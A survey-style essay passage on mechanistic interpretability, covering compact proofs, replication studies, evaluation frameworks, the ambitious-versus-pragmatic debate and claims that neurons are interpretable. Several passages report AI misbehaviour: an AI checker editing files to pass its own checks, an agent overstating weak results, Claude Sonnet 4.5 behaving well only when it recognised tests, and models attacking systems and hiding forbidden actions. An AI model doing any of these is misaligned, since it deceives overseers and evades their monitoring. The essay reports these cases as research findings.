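Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both the matrix pattern reported by Chughtai's team and the coset pattern reported by Stander's team in every network they examined. But neither earlier team had fully explained how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Chughtai's team had not worked out how the network multiplied its matrices, and many different sets of weights would have fitted Stander's description, including some that would perform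 badly.

Wu and colleagues found that each neuron was built from a small set of vectors that the group's elements rearrange among themselves. This accounts for both patterns and solves the first paper's puzzle of why networks learned one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the rare kind needs 100.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a *compact proof*, a calculation that uses the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network. The simplest guarantee comes from trying every input. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to try. A good explanation should allow a shortcut:

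1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the largest amount by which the real network could differ from it.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

If the right answer leads by 5 and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

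They tried this on 100 networks. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. They got no guarantee for any network from the coset explanation, and no useful one from the first team's explanation. Their own method failed on about half the networks. In many of those, they found that the weights did not fit their explanation, so the failures had correctly exposed gaps in their understanding.

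They then repeated Stander's causal experiments on a network where the coset explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. These interventions could have refuted the explanation, but passing them was only weak evidence for it. A compact proof has the opposite weakness, since a failed proof may mean only that the researchers were too cautious in turning an informal explanation into mathematics.

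Lan and colleagues therefore overstate how hard it is to compare the first two papers, though the comparison did take a third project. Nobody on the three teams listed a large AI company as an affiliation, although Nanda had worked at Anthropic. Company control over publication therefore can't explain the contradiction.

### What happened when researchers reran the work?

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested research projects by running their code. They built an AI system that checks whether a project's conclusions match its results, whether its experiments can be repeated and whether its findings extend to new models or data. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check.

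We can infer little from that figure about companies or about published research in general. The headline rate covers all 30 projects, 20 of which AI agents produced. Ten of those were attempts to repeat known results, and ten were answers to open questions. Humans wrote the other ten projects. Bau co-wrote seven of these, including ROME, and none of the ten was a lab writeup from a company's own site.

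A failure also did not necessarily mean that a finding was false. The system ran each check three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. Missing software packages and needlessly repeated code both counted as failures. Some problems were more serious. One university project's published files lacked code for two experiments reported in the paper. An AI agent claimed that its results "strongly" supported the usual account of the indirect-object circuit, although its own circuit had scored −4.2% of the model's performance.

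Three authors checked the same projects by hand, with one person per project. They found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these and another 51 they had missed, mostly by running code. People took 2.2 hours per project on average, which helps explain why conference reviewers rarely attempt this. But in early runs the AI system sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, so it needed supervision too.

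AI may make replication easy enough to become routine. *Mechanist* had an AI system reproduce 16 existing papers, though to test the system's reliability rather than the papers'. Lan and colleagues also mention Second Look Research, which publishes replications of interpretability and AI safety work.

### Benchmarks, baselines and explanatory virtues

Replication shows whether a result recurs, but a misleading experiment can give the same result every time. To detect this, researchers need to compare the method with others and test it on cases where it should fail.

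A *benchmark* provides the first kind of comparison by giving every method the same task. Barez and colleagues list several. MIB compares ways of finding circuits and causal variables, RAVEL tests whether a method can locate a particular concept, and AxBench tests how well methods steer a model towards one. Benchmarks limit an author's freedom to choose a favourable example. But a method that does well on one task, such as factual recall, may do badly on another, such as reasoning.

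A *null baseline* provides the second kind. Suppose disabling a five-head circuit lowers a model's score from 4 to 1, a loss of 75%. That result is less impressive if disabling five random heads lowers the score to 1.5, a loss of 62.5%. In one of the AI-generated projects that Bai and colleagues checked, the agent presented its proposed circuit as important even though disabling it did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components.

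Barez and colleagues combine such checks into a framework with five parts:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it, which is a different use of the word from Wang's.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the explanation covers.
- **Stability:** whether the finding survives a new random seed or a reworded prompt.
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.
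- **Human interpretability:** whether people who read the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who don't.

They admit that running every test takes a lot of resources and that the pass marks are somewhat arbitrary. They also colour the main citations in their survey to separate formally published work from work without peer review, so readers can see how much the field relies on each.

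None of these checks settles which of two explanations to prefer when both fit the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with the dispute over group operations and turn to the philosophy of science for help. They collect *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from four traditions:

| Tradition | What it values | Question for an interpretability researcher |
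|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accurate, precise predictions that connect many observations | Does one account cover several results, or only each result separately? |
| Kuhnian | Consistency, simplicity and success on new problems | Does the account predict data collected after it was written? |
| Deutschian | Claims that are testable and hard to vary | Could the author rescue the account from any result by adding an exception? |
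| Nomological | General laws | Does the account follow from a principle that holds for many networks? |

They give most of these a mathematical definition. An explanation *E* is *hard to vary*, for example, if no small change to it increases

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*

where accuracy means the probability that *E* gives to the observed data. Suppose the two terms are −20 and 50 for some explanation, giving −70. Adding an exception improves the first term to −16 but raises the complexity to 60, and the total falls to −76. The exception is not worth having. If it had improved the first term to −5, the total would have risen to −65, and the original explanation would have been too easy to improve.

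The framework is hard to apply numerically because a written explanation of a circuit rarely assigns a probability to the data, and researchers can measure complexity in several ways that rank explanations differently. It is more useful as a list of questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws and explanations that unify many observations, and they favour compact proofs because these take many of the virtues into account. Jaburi had also helped write the paper that applied compact proofs to the disputed networks, so he was assessing a method he had worked on.

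### Can open criticism be stricter than peer review?

Conference reviewers must read many papers by a deadline. Bai and colleagues report that NeurIPS submissions grew from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run code. A forum reader who doubts a result can spend a month checking it and publish the outcome, even if it is only a small correction.

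The mechanistic interpretability community has often shared and critiqued work informally. Causal scrubbing and the replication of Conjecture's sparse autoencoder experiment both appeared as forum posts. Wu's and Lan's teams both cited Casper's critical posts. Casper, Nanda and Chan gave Wang and colleagues feedback on the indirect-object paper. All three knew the methods well, which authors can't count on from reviewers at a large conference.

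Forum criticism is voluntary, so a famous result may attract a dozen critics while an obscure one gets none, and an author can ignore them all. A conference at least assigns someone to read each paper. Forum critics may also share the authors' assumptions, as the community's neglect of earlier work on probing suggests. Open criticism is stricter than peer review when a capable reader chooses to examine a result, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

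Lan and colleagues want to make such criticism more systematic through *continuous review*, which would go on after publication alongside ordinary peer review. Their proposed platform would collect findings about each claim and let researchers use them as evidence when debating guidelines on open pages. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and, if one failed, warn everyone following that claim. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews, which might help them find jobs.

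Biologists set a precedent for the guidelines when they agreed on the minimum information required in reports of microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Lan and colleagues want similarly modest rules, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. Most of them work at the startup Martian, so this demand for outside scrutiny comes largely from a company.

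### How much was due to the companies?

Three other causes explain most of the weak evidence. The first is that the field is young, and researchers had to learn how patching could mislead them before they could require safeguards against it. Wang and colleagues published their criteria in 2022, and Makelov's team described the dormant-route illusion a year later using the same task.

Machine learning had loose standards of its own. Researchers used saliency maps for years before Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that one popular class of them hardly depended on whether the network had been trained. NLP researchers had a similar debate about attention in 2019. In Lin and Liu's audit, all three abstracts on causal abstraction, which grew out of academic work, seemed to use validation metrics in place of assumptions, as did all six on sparse autoencoders. These samples are tiny, but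 they give no sign that the habit was limited to companies.

The third cause is the difficulty of the causal problem, which a university team with excellent referees would face too. Networks contain backup components, the number of possible combinations is enormous, and different circuits can sometimes explain the same behaviour equally well.

Company origins affected which kinds of evidence became familiar. Olah's group had time for long case studies and a web format that suited them, and newcomers learned to admire that style. If the field had started at computer vision conferences, its first papers would probably have looked more like Network Dissection, with scores that could be compared. Such scores would have made cherry-picking harder, but they might not have revealed the circuits.

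Companies also control who can check a result. Anyone can test the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, and researchers continue to find gaps in the explanation. When Anthropic reports an experiment on Claude's activations, a referee or forum critic can examine the reasoning or try something similar on an open model, but can't repeat the experiment without Anthropic's permission.

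## Do researchers agree on what the field is for?

Researchers do not agree on what the field is for. Some want to reverse-engineer neural networks as fully as possible, which they call *ambitious* interpretability. Others practise *pragmatic* interpretability, using whatever internal methods help solve a stated problem, usually one in AI safety. Google DeepMind's team publicly switched from the ambitious aim to the pragmatic one in December 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Researchers also disagree about methods, and those with the same aim may still differ on whether to study neurons or sparse autoencoders.

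### Does the field have a paradigm?

A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, includes a community's shared problems, model solutions, and standards for judging new work. Physics students, for instance, learn Newton's laws by solving problems about pendulums and inclined planes, and later treat unfamiliar problems as variations on these.

Mechanistic interpretability has model solutions of this kind. Newcomers study induction heads and the indirect-object circuit, then look for similar circuits elsewhere. Researchers also share the broad problem of working out what algorithm a network has learned. They agree much less on standards, as the disputes over activation patching show.

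Olah and colleagues described interpretability as a field without a paradigm in 2020, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* notes that people still often call it "pre-paradigmatic". Sharkey (2025) disagreed in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a forum post based on a talk at Google DeepMind. Sharkey argued that the field has a paradigm and has gone through two "waves", or mini-paradigms, within it, that the second wave had recently entered a crisis, and that a third might be about to start. In Kuhn's theory, a crisis comes when a paradigm has built up too many *anomalies*, or results it can't explain.

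Sharkey thinks the field inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of simple neural networks. According to elsiejang1's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Sharkey also said that researchers treat "feature" as a fundamental term but can't adequately define it.

The field's history fits this outline fairly well. The Circuits team explained individual neurons until it found some that seemed to have several meanings. Superposition explained why, and researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would separate the meanings, but the autoencoders did worse than simple probes on some practical tasks. "Crisis" may be too strong, though, because these disappointments mostly concern one popular tool.

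An earlier forum post, *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, took the opposite view. It imagines researchers who have no concept of entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system, but have found something that measures it. They notice that it responds more when the system is warmer and when two separate gases mix, and conclude that it has two unrelated functions. The post also argues that damaging parts of a microprocessor to see what stops working fails to reveal how the chip is organised, even though engineers understand microprocessors completely. The post equates this method with activation patching, though it is closer to switching components off.

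The two posts are less opposed than their titles suggest, because a field can have a paradigm that isn't good enough. In a reply, Adam Shai agreed with much of Sharkey's post but thought it unfortunate that interpretability had inherited this paradigm, since computational research on brains had proved so hard.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had changed direction. The eight authors included Chughtai, who had come to the field through MATS, and McDougall, who had founded ARENA.

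The team gave two broad reasons: rapid AI progress had created new opportunities for useful safety work, and the field's own record was mixed. Interpretability had produced some practical successes, but these came from very incomplete understanding, and near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. Nanda had already reached a similar conclusion in the 2025 interview with Wiblin, who wrote in his summary that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

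Sparse autoencoders were the team's main example of what had gone wrong. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on them, and had reduced the standard measure of error, which is the drop in a model's performance when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. But they could not say how small that drop had to be before an autoencoder was useful. Six months after Anthropic's 2023 report, they felt they had learned little about whether the method could describe any activation in an interpretable way. They learned far more from trying it on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where a failure would be clear.

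Nanda, Engels and colleagues proposed that researchers start from a *North Star*, the real goal, and choose a *proxy task*, an objective test that measures progress towards it. A proxy task is good only if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. A focused project begins with a proxy task, while an exploratory one can begin with curiosity, as long as the researcher sets a time limit and uses a proxy task to check any findings. The group also recommended "method minimalism", in which researchers first try prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and invent a new method only if these fail.

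Their leading example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's team therefore changed its activations:

*x*′ = *x* − α*v*

Here *x* is the original activation, *v* is a direction associated with recognising a test, and α sets the size of the change. With this direction suppressed, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers could interfere with the model's ability to recognise a test without knowing how that ability worked. However, the 8% rate comes from testing an altered model, so it doesn't measure how often the normal model misbehaves in use.

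The team said its proposal was too broad to count as mechanistic interpretability, but it considered the question of whether it counted unimportant. It didn't say that ambitious work was useless or should stop. Nanda, Engels and colleagues addressed their advice to researchers in industry and academia "who share our goals", and someone who mainly wants to know how networks work may not share those goals.

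### The case for full understanding

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that great scientists could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries. Newton or Darwin, the commenter argued, might never have developed their theories if they had considered only projects likely to produce useful results within ten years. The commenter thought that much of the AI safety field had given up on fundamental progress before younger researchers learned that it was possible. Another commenter replied that most progress is incremental, and that people can greatly reduce a risk without a complete theory of intelligence.

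This disagreement is partly about time. A theory that takes thirty years to develop may be a great scientific achievement, but it would come too late for someone who expects dangerous AI in five. It is also about whether researchers can recognise progress without a practical test. Newton could check his predictions against the movements of the planets, whereas sparse autoencoder researchers had spent months improving a score whose meaning was unclear.

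*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the main reply from the other side, restated the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work. It argued that a mechanistic explanation can make it much easier to find out what is happening in a model. As evidence of progress, it cited increasingly simple circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour more faithfully, including its author's recent work on "circuit sparsity". OpenAI had published research of this kind in November 2025. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* described training models whose steps are simpler and easier to trace, instead of untangling an ordinary model afterwards. Such models can supply clean examples, but explanations of them may not apply to the models people actually use.

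*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, warns that researchers will pursue practical scores at the expense of understanding. Interpretability methods take extra effort, but the pragmatic approach judges them against methods that don't examine the model's internals. Suppose a circuit analysis takes six months and detects 90% of a model's lies, while a classifier that uses only the model's answers takes a day and detects 92%. A pragmatist would choose the classifier, even if the circuit analysis explained why the model lied. The post also criticises tools that translate activations into ordinary sentences. Those sentences may describe thoughts the model never had, and the tools don't show which part of an activation led to which sentence, so they provide neither reliable monitoring nor much understanding.

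The DeepMind team's exploratory projects partly address this worry, since they let researchers follow their curiosity for a while. But every project still ends with a proxy task, and a discovery with no immediate use could fail it.

Ambitious work can also have a practical purpose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to use the structure a model learned in training to calculate the probability that it will fail catastrophically. Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that developers could then train the model to reduce this probability, even if nobody had ever seen the failure happen. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. ARC still has to solve difficult theoretical problems before the method could work, but its goal is as directly about safety as anything DeepMind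 proposed.

By 2026, the disagreement was prominent enough to shape the field's main workshop. In their abstract for the ICML meeting, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote that they had designed the programme to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

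One reason was that Anthropic's safety researchers increasingly needed to know why models misbehaved. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time, which its written answers may not reveal.

The team also worried that reading a model's written reasoning would become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations might catch what the text leaves out. Lindsey also wrote that the team needed interpretability to anticipate how Anthropic's training would shape its models' alignment.

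The update keeps some basic research on what it calls the science of "model cognition and generalization", such as describing a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction rather than listing every component and connection. One example is the team's paper from earlier in 2026 on a global workspace in language models. It introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. The tool averages measurements of how small changes in an activation affect later calculations, and some of these measurements are very noisy. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code for an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, measures each cluster separately and mostly discards those that give poor readings. This is research on methods, but the same tool could help investigators find out which concepts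 a model was representing when it misbehaved.

### How large a departure was this?

Anthropic's purpose changed less than its plan. Its first paper on transformers and Olah's 2021 call for grant proposals were already concerned with harmful or deceptive models, and the company had wanted to understand models fully largely because it expected this to make AI safer. The DeepMind team likewise described its new approach as a better way to help advanced AI go well.

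Both teams also changed gradually. Lindsey's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already a good example of pragmatic research a year before Anthropic's announcement. Google DeepMind had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders months before it published its new vision.

The change is much larger for anyone who valued a complete explanation for its own sake. *Zoom In* had argued for studying circuits almost entirely on scientific grounds, and researchers can build a successful monitor without answering the paper's questions about how networks work. Two researchers can therefore agree that a probe detects deception perfectly and still disagree about whether the project has succeeded.

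### Are neural networks "already clean"?

In October 2026, between the two companies' announcements, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay arguing that full understanding was closer than almost anyone believed. Cammarata, one of the field's founders, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, claimed that researchers, including the Circuits team, had misread the early evidence for superposition.

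Part of that evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. If it did, some later neuron should have read the car feature back out of that combination, but Cammarata now says that none does. Another famous example was the neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape common to both. If so, it resembles the imaginary entropy detector, which seemed to have two functions only because its observers had missed the connection between them.

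The Circuits team had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools. After improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks used broader categories, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

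The essay extends the argument to language models. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, which the essay calls *poles*. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many of the apparently unrelated jobs had grown out of one another. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

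These figures are much higher than in Cammarata's earlier work at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The studies used different models, tools and definitions, so the difference doesn't measure how much clearer networks have become. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. People can also usually think of a connection between two meanings if they are determined to find one. A description is more convincing if it predicts how the neuron will respond to text its author has not seen.

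Some readers called the essay a historic advance, but *Media Monitor* also reports strong doubts. Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda thought Cammarata had used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

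Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Researchers might be able to describe what makes almost every neuron respond without knowing how millions of neurons together produce an argument or a lie.

The first technical follow-up came from Cammarata's own company. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. According to inneratom-ai (2026) in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the team ran one test in which they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons at each layer for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

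That test used one model, so the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. An explanation of one prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is easy to describe.

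Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a more moderate conclusion about neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models.

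Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks it would cause too much interference in those neurons, but expects something like it in the shared running total that connects the layers, where there is more need to save space. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons and researchers could still need sparse autoencoders, or something better, for the running total.

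Cammarata's dispute with sparse autoencoder researchers is mainly about methods, because both sides have tried to understand the whole network. Shone and Dunlap share Cammarata's interest in neurons but used them for practical safety tasks. The two kinds of disagreement cut across each other:

| | To understand the network | To solve a stated safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Study neurons | Cammarata's essay | Shone and Dunlap's detection of harmful text |
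| Study sparse autoencoder features | Anthropic's 2023 report on a one-layer model | Google DeepMind's test for harmful intentions |

Better evidence about neurons could change which row a researcher chooses. It could also change the column, since full understanding is a more attractive goal if it looks achievable. But it can't settle how much an explanation with no practical use is worth.

### Will academics continue without the labs?

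In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that safety researchers and their charitable funding might leave the field while others carried on. This has only partly come true. The DeepMind and Anthropic teams have moved away from full reverse engineering, but they still study the insides of models. Their announcements don't show what has happened to charitable grants.

Companies are still interested in the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A company may therefore pay for ambitious research if it expects a useful product, but it could just as easily withdraw the money.

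Some academics still do reverse engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it. Its list of notable names includes the professors Bau, Belinkov and Mueller, as well as Geiger, who has worked at both Stanford and Goodfire. But the list also includes Olah and Leo Gao, known for their work at Anthropic and OpenAI. The estimate doesn't separate universities from companies, so it can't show that academics have replaced the effort that the labs withdrew.

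Some of the academics on the list, such as Belinkov and Geiger, were interpreting language models before Anthropic existed. Their reasons for continuing may not include explaining an entire network.
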